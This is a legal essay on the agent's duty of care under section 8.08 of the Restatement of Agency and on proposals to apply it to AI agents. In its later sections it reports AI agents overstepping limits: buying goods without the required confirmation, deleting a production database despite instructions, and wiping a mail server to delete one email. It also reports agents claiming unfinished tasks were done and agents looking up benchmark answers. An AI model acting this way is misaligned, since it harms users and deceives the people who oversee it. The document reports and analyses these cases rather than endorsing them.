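# The agent's duty of care, competence and diligence as a standard for AI agents

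## What the law requires of a human agent

The agent's duty of care, competence and diligence is the rule of American law that sets how well a person must perform when acting for someone else. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, published its current form in 2006 as section 8.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Some legal scholars now propose applying the rule to software. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on it for the standard of care that AI agents should meet. But the drafters wrote it for people and organisations, and it is easiest to understand through a case that doesn't involve software.

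Suppose a small firm keeps its stock on the ground floor of a building near a river, and the owner asks someone to renew its property insurance. The old policy covered flood through an endorsement, a page added to the standard form to extend its cover. The new policy leaves out the endorsement, and nobody notices until a flood ruins the stock and the insurer refuses to pay. Whether the person who handled the renewal must compensate the firm depends mostly on who they were and what they had agreed to do.

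### Principals, agents and Restatements

The firm is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf and under whose control an agent acts. Whoever agrees to handle the renewal on those terms is its *legal agent*. Under section 1.01, reprinted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person "manifests assent" to another's acting on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. The definition does not require payment. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) illustrates it with a bicycle shop. A volunteer who repairs bikes by the owner's handbook is the owner's agent, but someone who ignores the handbook, sets his own hours and does the repairs in the alley is not, because the owner no longer controls the work.

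The label "agent" also does not determine whom a person legally represents. In insurance, the word often describes someone who sells on an insurer's behalf. But in *Weinlood v. Fisher & Associates* (1999), a Kansas appellate court held that an independent insurance agent who procures a policy for a client is the client's agent. The broker in the example is this kind of agent.

An *AI agent* is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal a user has set. The name comes from computer science and has no legal effect. Whether such software could ever be a legal agent is disputed, and Kleinberger (2011) says in a textbook that it could not.

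A Restatement summarizes the rules that American courts have developed in a field, in numbered sections with official comments. Agency law is mainly state law, and a section binds nobody until a court adopts it, but courts often do. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the 2006 version as its Reporter, writes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the three successive Restatements of agency law (1933, 1958 and 2006) have made the states' rules more alike, and that even the seven states with agency codes often reach the same results as the rest.

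### The ordinary level

The first of Section 8.08's three sentences requires "the care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". The required level of performance depends on whom the agent is compared with, and that changes with the job.

If the owner asks her office assistant, rather than a broker, to renew the expiring policy, the law expects the care that other office assistants with as little training in insurance would take on the same errand. They would presumably contact the insurer in time, check the address and the sums insured, and make sure the premium was paid. They might not compare the two policies and count the endorsements, in which case the assistant has probably met the standard without doing so. Chest of Books' *Sec. 37. Duty Of Agent To Obey Instructions*, taken from an older American textbook, gives the example of a householder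 who knowingly hires a common labourer to do plumbing and so cannot hold him responsible where he might hold a professional plumber responsible.

In *Weinlood*, the Kansas court required an insurance broker to use the care, skill and diligence of "a reasonably prudent and competent agent" to secure the cover the client ordered. The court added that the client may assume the broker obtained it, and that a client with no reason to think otherwise is not negligent for leaving the policy unread. A broker who loses an endorsement at renewal therefore has a weak case, and cannot argue that such a client should have noticed it was missing.

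The broker's best reply is that nobody ordered flood cover. Property Insurance Coverage Law's *2019 U.S. 50 State Insurance Agent Standard of Care Update* (2020) quotes a 2012 federal ruling, *Wilson Works v. Great American*, on the view most states take. On that view, insurance agents owe their clients reasonable care and diligence, but without a special relationship they have no continuing duty to advise on whether cover is available or sufficient. Courts apply this quite strictly. In a Michigan case in the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, a business alleged that its insurance agency had assured it that its cover was adequate, but the court still found no duty to advise because the business had not established a special relationship. If the small firm had never carried flood cover, a broker who renewed the policy unchanged would probably have done enough, however close the firm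 was to the river. The word "renew" saves the owner's case, because most people would take it as an order for the same cover as before.

These questions concern particular conversations and documents, and judges are wary of deciding them without a trial. An Ohio appeals court revived the negligence claims of an automotive business's owner against his insurance agency because the two sides still disagreed about material facts (Huffman, 2024).

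The Restatement and the courts word the standard slightly differently. Section 8.08 refers to what agents "normally" do, while judges tend to write of what a "reasonably prudent" agent would do. Rhee (2025), in *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms*, treats the two as the same and calls the rule the tort standard of the reasonable agent. They will usually lead to the same result, but could differ if a whole trade were careless. If brokers normally never checked old endorsements against new ones, a broker who also failed to check would meet the Restatement's literal standard but might not meet a test of reasonable prudence.

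All of this is subject to any agreement with the principal. Citing the official comments, DeMott explains that the parties may raise or lower the standard and may set benchmarks for the effort the principal can expect. The broker might promise to compare every renewal with the expiring policy line by line, or might stipulate that the client will do so. A promise can be quite informal. The National Law Review reports a court ruling that an insurance agent who expressly agreed on one occasion to do a specific task for a policyholder could owe a duty of care in doing it, even if the agent did not regularly do such tasks. Where the parties have not agreed on a point, the law supplies a standard. In *State Automobile & Casualty Underwriters v. Salisbury* (1972), the Utah Supreme Court held that contract primarily determines what principal and agent owe each other, but that each may also assume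 the other will perform with reasonable care, competence and diligence.

### Care, competence and diligence

Care, competence and diligence overlap, and courts seldom separate them, but they describe different ways of failing. Care is attention to what could go wrong for the principal. A broker who knows what a flood endorsement is, but skims a new policy and misses that it lacks one, has failed in care. Competence is the skill the work requires, and DeMott notes that including it in the rule ties an agent's breach to the law of professional malpractice. A broker who reads every page of the policy but does not understand that it excludes flood has taken enough care but lacks competence.

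Diligence means making an effort and acting promptly. Suppose the insurer writes to the broker that it will no longer cover flood at that address, and the letter sits in a tray for six weeks. Even a broker who understood the risk and would eventually have dealt with it properly has not been diligent. According to ePerils' *Insurance Agents / Brokers E & O*, a trade guide to claims of this sort, an agent who undertakes to get insurance must get it in time or tell the client that it cannot. The guide also describes a 1988 Florida case in which the accident happened before the policy was in place. The agency escaped liability, even though it had failed to get the policy in time, because the evidence showed that it had been reasonably diligent in trying.

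### Skill the agent has

Under the second sentence of section 8.08, "special skills or knowledge possessed by an agent" are among the circumstances considered in deciding whether the agent acted with due care and diligence. DeMott interprets this as skill above the norm for similarly situated agents, and also cites section 12 of the Restatement of Torts.

If the office assistant had spent ten years in an insurer's claims department, he would know that endorsements sometimes drop off at renewal. An ordinary assistant who overlooked the missing page might be blameless, but this one would have known where to look, and a court may take that into account against him even if the owner didn't know about his past. His knowledge is only one circumstance among several, and he is still judged as an office assistant running an errand, not as a broker. A court may likewise take into account a broker's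 expertise in flood risk. The rule concerns only skill the agent has, so it doesn't affect an assistant who knows nothing about insurance.

### Skill the agent claims

Under the third sentence, an agent who claims special skill or knowledge must perform at the level of agents who have it. The claim changes whom the law compares the agent with, whereas skill that an agent has but doesn't claim is only one factor to weigh.

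Suppose an office assistant falsely tells the owner that he is a qualified broker, and says he can handle the insurance renewal himself. If the renewed policy turns out to lack flood cover, the law judges him by the standard of a broker rather than an office assistant, even if he believed he was up to the job. Had he not claimed that expertise, he might not have been liable for the same conduct.

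The Massachusetts Appeals Court applied this idea to an insurance agent in *Bicknell, Inc. v. Havlin* (1980), decided under the previous Restatement. According to Agency Checklists (2014), the client was a product distribution business with a large commercial account, and the agent had advised it on specific coverage for a particular risk. The court held that the extent of an independent insurance agent's duty depends at least partly on "the degree of skill which he represents himself to possess". It also quoted a treatise on insurance law, according to which a person can claim a skill without stating it, by carrying on a business that implies it.

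The treatise's reason is that the principal is entitled to rely on what the agent claims to know. This suggests that an owner who knew all along that her assistant lacked the claimed knowledge would have a much weaker complaint. But under the rule as DeMott states it, the agent's claim is decisive, and reliance is not a separate condition.

### An objective test, owed to the principal

The test is objective. It compares what the agent did with what comparable agents would have done, so an agent who tried his best and fell short has still breached the duty. The Minnesota Court of Appeals measures an insurance agent against "a reasonably prudent person engaged in the insurance business". It requires a client suing for negligence to prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damages. A claim that looks strong can fail on causation. If no insurer would have sold a firm flood cover for a ground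 floor beside a river, a broker's carelessness in arranging that cover did not cause the firm's loss, though the firm may have lost the chance to move its stock upstairs.

The agent owes this duty only to the principal. Suppose some of the ruined goods belonged to a customer who had left them with the firm for repair. The customer was not the broker's principal, so the customer cannot sue the broker under section 8.08. An outsider needs a duty from another source, usually the general law of negligence. Courts sometimes allow an outsider to sue. DeMott cites, for example, a 2013 Iowa case in which the rule against recovering purely financial loss did not stop an intended beneficiary from suing the securities representative who had done a client's estate planning.

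### Loyalty and ordinary negligence

An agent who is skilful, attentive and prompt can still wrong the principal by being disloyal. Section 8.01 imposes a separate duty "to act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the agency. If the broker left out flood cover because an insurer paid a secret bonus for placing the cheaper policy, the owner could complain of disloyalty even if the property never flooded. DeMott gives the similar example of an agent who takes a bribe. The agent is liable even if the principal cannot show harm, and may have to hand over the gain or forfeit the commission. By contrast, a principal who complains only of poor work generally has to show a loss.

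The two duties also have different rules on consent. A general clause in the broker's terms of business can lower the standard of performance, but a principal's consent to disloyal conduct must concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction to be expected in the ordinary course. The agent must also have disclosed the material facts, unless the principal already knows them or does not wish to know them.

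The duty is more closely related to ordinary negligence, since breach of section 8.08 is itself a kind of negligence. But the agent's duty exists only because two people agreed that one would act for the other, whereas everyone owes some care not to injure strangers. The agent's duty also covers more kinds of financial harm. The economic loss rule often prevents one party to a contract from suing the other in tort over purely financial harm, such as the harm caused by a missing endorsement. DeMott explains that the rule does not apply where the agent's duty arises from the agency relationship independently of the contract. In her example, *Lawyers Title v. Rex Title* (2002), an agent issued a title insurance policy without first getting a lien on the property released. The federal appeals court found a breach of a duty of care that was independent of the written agency agreement.

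This rule is more demanding than the ones business law applies to other people who manage someone else's affairs. According to Rhee, partners and the managers of limited liability companies breach their duty of care only by gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing, and corporate managers only by gross negligence in how they reach decisions. Rhee thinks the differences are deliberate. In his account, the standard should soften as the work grows more complex, the manager's exposure to liability grows, the owner becomes better able to spread the risk across other investments, and supervision grows more distant. Supervision matters because a principal who is close enough to watch and correct the agent contributes to the work. An agent without that help runs a greater risk of liability and will want a more lenient standard in return. Rhee's only historical evidence is the conversion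 of Goldman Sachs from a partnership to a public corporation, so the explanation remains a theory. It does fit the small firm, whose owner has few other investments to spread the risk across and works close enough to an assistant to supervise them.

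## Proposals to apply the standard to AI agents

Suppose the owner of the small firm uses an AI agent instead of an assistant or a broker. She connects it to her email and the insurer's website and tells it to renew the policy, but it buys one without the flood endorsement. She has no broker to sue. Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, discusses liability for AI agents in the last few pages of his article. He wants liability to compensate the people AI agents harm and to give those who build and use the agents a reason to be careful. He asks who should be liable, in what circumstances, and by what standard of care.

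### Kolt's three questions

Kolt thinks a naive use of agency law could make it harder to assign liability well. Developers, deployers and users all influence what an AI agent does, and each could try to escape blame by pointing to its autonomy. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much the principal controls the agent, and Kolt quotes another scholar's warning that a company could use this rule to avoid liability for a program by failing to control it. Kolt would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. He would ask who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design, and who has the money and technical skill to act. For the missing endorsement, these factors mostly point to the developer or deployer, although the owner could have read the policy.

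Kolt finds agency law more helpful for deciding when liability arises. Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if it was within the agent's actual authority or the principal later ratified it. Section 7.05 adds liability for the principal's own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. However, the Restatement limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and he is unsure whether that limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

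Kolt discusses section 8.08 only under the third question, the standard of care, and gives it a single paragraph. He quotes its language on the ordinary level of care and special skills, says that agency law offers "useful guidance" here, draws one inference and raises one objection to it. Early in the article, he explains that he uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and does not examine whether it legally applies to AI agents. He repeats this in a footnote to the pages on liability.

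Eliza Mik, who reviewed an earlier draft in November 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, read him the same way. She was less comfortable with his premise that AI agents are actors rather than tools, and objected that he does not say when a tool becomes an actor or whether autonomy is a matter of degree. This matters for the standard of care because a tool cannot be diligent or careless. If a program is only a tool, the natural questions are whether its maker built it properly and its user used it sensibly.

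### Specialised and general-purpose agents

Kolt infers that an AI agent developed or adapted for a particular domain should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent working in that domain. For example, an agent built for commercial insurance ought to notice a missing flood endorsement, while a general-purpose assistant might be excused for overlooking it. Kolt finds the higher standard reasonable at first glance because people should expect more of a more capable agent.

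He objects that well-resourced developers, such as OpenAI and Google, might avoid building specialised agents because the higher standard would expose them to more liability. Smaller companies would then build these agents, and with fewer resources they might make them less reliable and less safe.

The objection assumes that a general-purpose agent is held to a lower standard, but section 8.08 doesn't clearly provide for one. The rule's second sentence is about the skill or knowledge an agent possesses. Kolt moves from there to the purpose for which a developer built the agent, which is different. Desai and Riedl (2025) stay closer to the text in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, where they write that an agent with special skills or knowledge must act with the care that fits those skills or that knowledge.

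A general-purpose language model may well be able to explain what a flood endorsement is and why one might be dropped when a policy renews. If so, that knowledge may count against it, as it may against the office assistant who once worked in an insurer's claims department. A developer could not remove that knowledge by declining to sell an insurance product. The standard's second sentence could be rather harsh on general-purpose models, because they have absorbed something about nearly every trade. A model might answer a direct question about endorsements correctly, fail to check for one in the middle of a long task, and be judged more strictly because it had the knowledge.

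Kolt's paragraph leaves out the third sentence of section 8.08, on skill that an agent claims to have. That sentence further weakens his objection. If a developer advertises its general assistant as able to handle a small firm's insurance, then by analogy with the human rule, the assistant should be compared with agents who have that skill. The hard cases would be about what counts as a claim. A demonstration in which the assistant renews a company's property policy probably promises a broker's expertise, while a slogan as vague as "universal AI assistant", the description of a Google prototype that Kolt mentions, probably doesn't.

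So a developer could be confident of the lower standard only if its agent lacked the specialist's knowledge and nobody claimed that it had it. Few people would probably buy such an agent to renew a policy.

Part of the objection still holds, because unclaimed skill counts for less than claimed skill. A cautious developer could therefore sell a knowledgeable general-purpose model, state clearly that it is not for insurance work, and let a smaller company build an insurance agent on top of it. The smaller company would claim the skill and be held to the broker's standard, but it might have no money to pay a judgment. That is close to the outcome Kolt fears. His answer to the first question would help, because he would also consider who could have prevented the harm and can afford to pay for it, which may be the developer of the underlying model.

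It is also unclear how much a higher standard would deter anyone. Brokers are held to a stricter standard than office assistants, yet people still become brokers, because clients pay for their skill and skilled people make fewer mistakes. A specialised AI agent that makes fewer mistakes might likewise cost its developer less in claims, even under a stricter test. Kolt says only that the rule "could" have a deterrent effect, and he offers no evidence of how developers would respond.

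### From the principal to everyone else

Kolt's three questions are about harm that AI agents cause to anyone, but section 8.08 covers only what an agent owes its principal. He does not explain how the section would apply to harm to other people, which is a larger gap in the argument.

A rule modelled on section 8.08 would let the owner complain about the lost flood cover, but it would not let the customer whose goods the flood ruined complain. The rules Kolt borrows for his second question protect outsiders by making the principal pay. Suppose the AI agent, while renewing the policy, sent the insurer an email falsely accusing a neighbouring business of arson. Under rules like sections 7.04 and 7.05, the neighbour would seek compensation from the owner, the person whom section 8.08 protects. Desai and Riedl point out that agency law deals with three parties, and that it handles many of an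 outsider's contract problems through separate rules about what the outsider knew of the agent's position. Those rules don't measure how well the agent did its work.

The borrowed rule also leaves no one to owe the duty. Section 8.08 puts it on the agent, but an AI agent has no assets and cannot be a defendant. The developer is the obvious substitute but is not the owner's agent in any ordinary sense. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article by Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an AI agent while it works for somebody else. In her view, they fall outside the existing categories of agency law, so courts lack a clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. She would rework the fiduciary duties, such as loyalty, to account for them.

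Kolt's proposal is most defensible if it takes only the level of performance from section 8.08 and bases the duty itself on negligence law or a statute. That fits his description of agency law as a lens. It also means the proposal borrows less from agency law than it first appears to, because negligence law already requires reasonable care and takes special skill into account.

### No lighter duty for using software

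The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. Because liability in many areas of law depends on what someone intended, a company might escape it by giving a program work that an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin propose two objective standards that courts already apply to people and corporations. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could set intention aside and ask whether the conduct was reasonable.

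Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a subjective test for people. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the person understood that what they wrote was threatening. An objective test might have deterred other people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to today's programs, which have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. Their argument suits section 8.08 well, because that section's test is already objective and a court could apply it to software without asking what the software intended.

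From this they derive a rule, which Kolt quotes in a footnote, that in general nobody should get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Suppose a brokerage employs someone to compare expiring policies with new ones, and then gives the job to an AI agent. The brokerage still owes its clients the same duty. If the AI agent misses an endorsement that a competent human broker would have caught, the brokerage can't defend itself by showing that AI agents normally miss endorsements. Under this rule, the comparator in such cases is the human whom the software replaced. Mihailis Diamantis's pooled standard would instead use the combined rate of harm of all the humans and AI systems doing the activity.

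The rule against reduced duties applies only when an AI agent replaces a human who owed a duty. It does not cover an owner who used to renew the policy herself, because she has not replaced anyone who owed her a duty. The rule also sets only a minimum. If AI agents become much better than brokers at spotting missing endorsements, it does not establish whether courts should expect more of them.

Ayres and Balkin insist that responsibility stays with people and companies, which leaves an injured person with someone to sue. Those who use an AI program are responsible for what it does on their behalf. Companies are responsible if they design, train or supervise one carelessly, and those who host a program for others must make it reasonably safe in ordinary use. According to the Regulatory Review, Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors go further and propose placing legal duties directly on AI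 agents, without necessarily making them legal persons.

They write that a company using AI for fiduciary functions must provide the "highest" care, which fits awkwardly with section 8.08. The Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, yet section 8.08 requires only the normal level of care. If "highest" is taken literally, the brokerage would owe its clients more care when it used software than when it used an employee, which contradicts the essay's statement that the rule should be the same for both. They may mean "care" to include loyalty, on which fiduciary law is strict. That reading removes the conflict, but then the phrase gives no guidance on how competent the software has to be.

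The other difficulty comes from Ayres and Balkin's treatment of defamation. Suppose a user asks a language model to list someone's crimes and it invents some. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than to a negligent journalist, because journalists are legally expected to investigate before they publish and a language model works by predicting text. The model's designers are liable if they were careless in choosing the training material, filtering harmful output, testing the system or keeping it up to date. A person who publishes the invented crimes remains subject to ordinary defamation law and must take reasonable steps to check them first.

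In insurance, the product comparison could leave the owner worse off. A developer might design and test its agent with reasonable care, and the agent might still lose her endorsement. A human broker who made the same mistake would probably have breached his duty, but the developer would not. The two approaches can be reconciled if the substitution rule applies to the brokerage, which answers for the work, and the product comparison applies to the developer, which answers for the design. This fits the paper's position that each company's duty depends on its part in producing the system. However, it offers little to an owner who gets her AI agent directly from the developer, and she would gain most from a duty modelled on section 8.08.

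### Duties by statute and by design

A bill now before Congress would create a duty for AI agents directly. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft by the Democratic senator from Virginia, covers software that a consumer authorises to act for them on large online platforms. The software would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

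The draft bill's wording is close to section 8.08, but it has no separate provision for special skill. Users also cannot waive the duty, whereas a client and a broker may agree on a lower standard. The bill places the duty on the software itself, and the company behind it must take reasonable measures to make the software comply. Violations count against the company only when they form a pattern or practice, so one lost endorsement would probably not be enough. The bill also does not allocate losses among the consumer, the seller, the platform and the provider. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected.

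*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that developers would meet by building certain features into their AI agents. Despite its name, the standard does not compare an AI agent with other agents. One required feature is a confirmation step, in which the AI agent must describe any irreversible, costly or legally significant action and get the user's approval before taking it. The argument for this approach is that a court can check whether a feature exists more easily than it can judge whether an AI system's output was reasonable. But an agent could tell a property owner that it was about to renew her insurance, get her approval, and then buy a policy without flood cover. The developer would have supplied the confirmation step even though the agent left her without that cover.

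## Objections that an AI agent cannot owe or meet the duty

Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of section 8.08, denies that AI agents are agents in the legal sense. If she is right, they cannot owe the duty the section describes. Other critics argue that liability cannot influence software, that developers can contract out of the duty, or that AI agents perform too erratically for a standard of care to fit them.

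### Software is not a legal agent

The central claim of DeMott's *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, is that agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the agent of neither (quoted in Mik's 2026 review, *A Warning on Agentic AI*). In Mik's account, DeMott reasons from the definition of agency, which requires two consenting persons. The agent must also answer for the losses it causes, so it needs assets. Software cannot consent and owns nothing, however long it can run without supervision.

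Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches the same conclusion from British, Australian and American law. In his abstract, he treats "AI agent" as a description of what the technology does, not as an accurate legal term (Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026).

This is probably right, and Kolt, who uses agency law only as a lens, does not dispute it. But a standard of care can be useful outside the relationship it came from, provided that a person or company owes the duty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. A British Columbia tribunal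 rejected this defence and awarded damages. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal could ask whether the airline had taken reasonable care without deciding whether a chatbot can be an agent.

DeMott also warns that using parts of agency law as an analogy risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning. Calling an AI system an agent may also bring in other agency rules. One of them treats a principal as knowing the material facts that the agent knows. Suppose the insurer had emailed the small firm's AI agent to say that it was dropping flood cover. In a dispute with the insurer, the owner would be treated as knowing this, even though she never saw the email. DeMott thinks the rule could simplify lawsuits over opaque systems. Mik is more cautious, because a company might be treated as knowing everything stored in a model's weights,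 the numbers set during training.

A court could avoid most of these objections by borrowing only section 8.08's level of performance. DeMott also borrows selectively. She suggests that apparent authority, which binds a principal to what an outsider reasonably believed the agent was authorised to do, could provide "anchor points for liability" when a company presents a tool to the public. Mik doubts this because someone using a shopping bot on Amazon's website may think they are dealing with Amazon, in which case there is no second entity whose authority they could have a belief about. She adds that if the software is a tool, its user's liability does not depend on apparent authority.

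Mik's objection that borrowing section 8.08 would be redundant is stronger than the objection that an AI system is not a legal agent. A business must already use its tools with reasonable care, so the borrowed standard might add nothing. But the two tests can give different results. If a business tests its software carefully and the software still drops the flood endorsement from a client's renewal, the business may have used the tool with reasonable care. A standard modelled on section 8.08 would let the client compare the renewal itself with a competent broker's work.

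Making AI agents legal persons would not solve the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Sometimes no such person can be identified when an AI agent acts. The reply to DeMott fails in those cases, because someone must still owe a duty to meet the borrowed standard.

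### Software has nothing to lose

Human agents are careful partly because they can lose money or clients if they are careless. Kolt finds it unclear how fines or social disapproval could work against an AI agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law enforces its duties through the agent's self-interest, and that an AI agent has no reputation, income or freedom for the law to threaten.

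Desai and Riedl would constrain AI agents through engineering instead. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look to computer science for ways to meet it. They rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, an insurer's API could refuse any purchase above a limit the owner had set. They also rely on value alignment, or training a model to avoid unwanted actions, and want developers to include the duty of loyalty in that training. Better explanations of what an AI agent has done, or is about to do, would help users reverse or prevent its mistakes.

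An API is better at stopping forbidden actions than careless ones. A request for a policy without a flood endorsement is valid, so the insurer's system would not reject it. Safeguards also fail. Rabanser and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator, asked only to find cheap eggs for delivery, bought some for $31.43, even though OpenAI's safeguard required the user's confirmation before a purchase. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

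The threat of a court judgment cannot deter software, but it can affect how much a developer spends on testing. Ayres and Balkin would keep responsibility with people and companies. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who used AI tools to set up a shopping website, write advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, which cost him money, and he kept testing the software to prevent further errors. This is one example, and he may have cared more about his customers' goodwill than about lawsuits.

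Deterrence works only if liability reaches a company that could have prevented the harm. Cheong and colleagues think this will be difficult because data suppliers, model trainers, hosts and application developers all shape an AI agent's behaviour. Without internal logs, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a harmful action came from poor testing, a risk the company knew about or a deliberate trade-off to avoid something worse. They also doubt that courts can use the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs employees commit within the scope of their employment. Courts often decide what falls outside that scope by looking at human failings such as drunkenness or personal motives, which software does not have.

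These are problems of proof, and Cheong and colleagues suggest ways to ease them. Courts or legislatures could shift the burden of proof to the company that holds the evidence, or impose strict liability (liability without fault) for defined kinds of harm. Developers could keep records showing who shaped the system's behaviour at each stage. McCullagh finds that developers and deployers of hacked systems are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as weak security, contributed to the risk. He thinks this leaves some victims without a remedy and supports considering strict liability or compulsory insurance. A standard of care would not help those victims much, because the company may have been careful.

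### Terms of service

An agreement can override the duty in section 8.08, and the companies that offer AI agents write the agreements. In its December 2024 terms of use for individuals, OpenAI offered its services "as is", told users to evaluate output for accuracy before using it, and capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Under a cap like that, a business owner paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 for ruined stock, whatever the stock was worth.

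American law places only modest limits on such clauses. Under section 195 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a company cannot exclude liability for harm it causes intentionally or recklessly, but courts often enforce clear exclusions of ordinary negligence. The best-known exception is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), where California's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital required patients to sign on admission. The court considered, among other things, how badly the public needed the service and whether patients had any power to bargain. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the same court held that a release generally cannot cover future gross negligence. Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which usually means one that the stronger party imposed and that is grossly one-sided.

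The owner would have a hard time overcoming the cap, because a missing endorsement is probably ordinary negligence and renewing insurance is less urgent than admission to a hospital. In practice, this is the most serious objection to borrowing section 8.08, at least when someone gets an AI agent directly from its developer.

The terms do not bind people who never accepted them. The customer whose goods were ruined while in the firm's care has not agreed to any cap, although that customer would have to rely on a duty from outside section 8.08. If a brokerage uses the AI agent, its clients have not accepted the developer's terms either. They can hold the brokerage to whatever it promised them, and the brokerage bears the loss for which the developer has excluded liability. A legislature could also forbid waivers, as Warner's bill would.

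Cheong and colleagues want developers to state plainly in product documentation that the system is not a fiduciary, owes no duty of loyalty and is not accountable in the ways that human agents are. Financial advisers already disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. The statement would correct a false impression that the word "agent" can give. It might also help developers in court, because a user who has read it can hardly claim to have expected a broker's care. It should help less if the developer also advertises its product as an expert in business insurance, because section 8.08 gives so much weight to claims of skill.

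### Inconsistent results

Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents fall short of any plausible threshold of competence. They rely largely on a study by Rabanser and colleagues, which they say evaluated 14 "frontier agents". The study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Some were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo, so "frontier" doesn't fit all of them well.

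Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the AI agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times and, where possible, turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers. They also reworded each instruction in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They measured reliability separately from accuracy, so an agent that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent.

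Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and some did worse when the instruction was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they mostly got worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Cheong and colleagues write that gains in accuracy "have not translated into reliability gains", which slightly overstates what the study found.

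The preprint they cite also contained an error that made the models look less consistent than they were. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction. The original formula scored a task zero unless all the attempts ended the same way, so four successes out of five scored zero, the same as three. The corrected score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five now score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

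With the corrected formula, the dashboard's 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency of outcome. The four most accurate agents, which complete about 75% to 80% of tasks, are also the four most consistent, at 0.81 to 0.87. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would have an average consistency score of only about 0.5 over five attempts. So the best agents probably fail mostly on the same tasks each time, which is closer to how people fail.

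Princeton's researchers still consider outcome consistency low. They have tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and report that accuracy jumped again while reliability rose much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers also found that some agents had been looking up GAIA's answers online, and have since blocked the common sources. A court should probably be careful about treating benchmark scores as evidence of competence.

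As evidence of failures outside benchmarks, Cheong and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In that study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using AI agents that had email accounts, file systems and lasting memory, and sometimes tried to make them misbehave. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another started background processes with no end condition, although it could describe the danger when asked about it in general terms. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. The paper describes eleven selected cases, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

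Cheong and colleagues conclude that a duty of care is of little use for failures this severe and unpredictable. The mail server case suggests the opposite. If an office assistant wiped a firm's mail server to get rid of one message, a court would easily find a breach. Failing a standard badly does not make it inapplicable, and bad failures are usually easier to judge than marginal ones.

### Uneven skill

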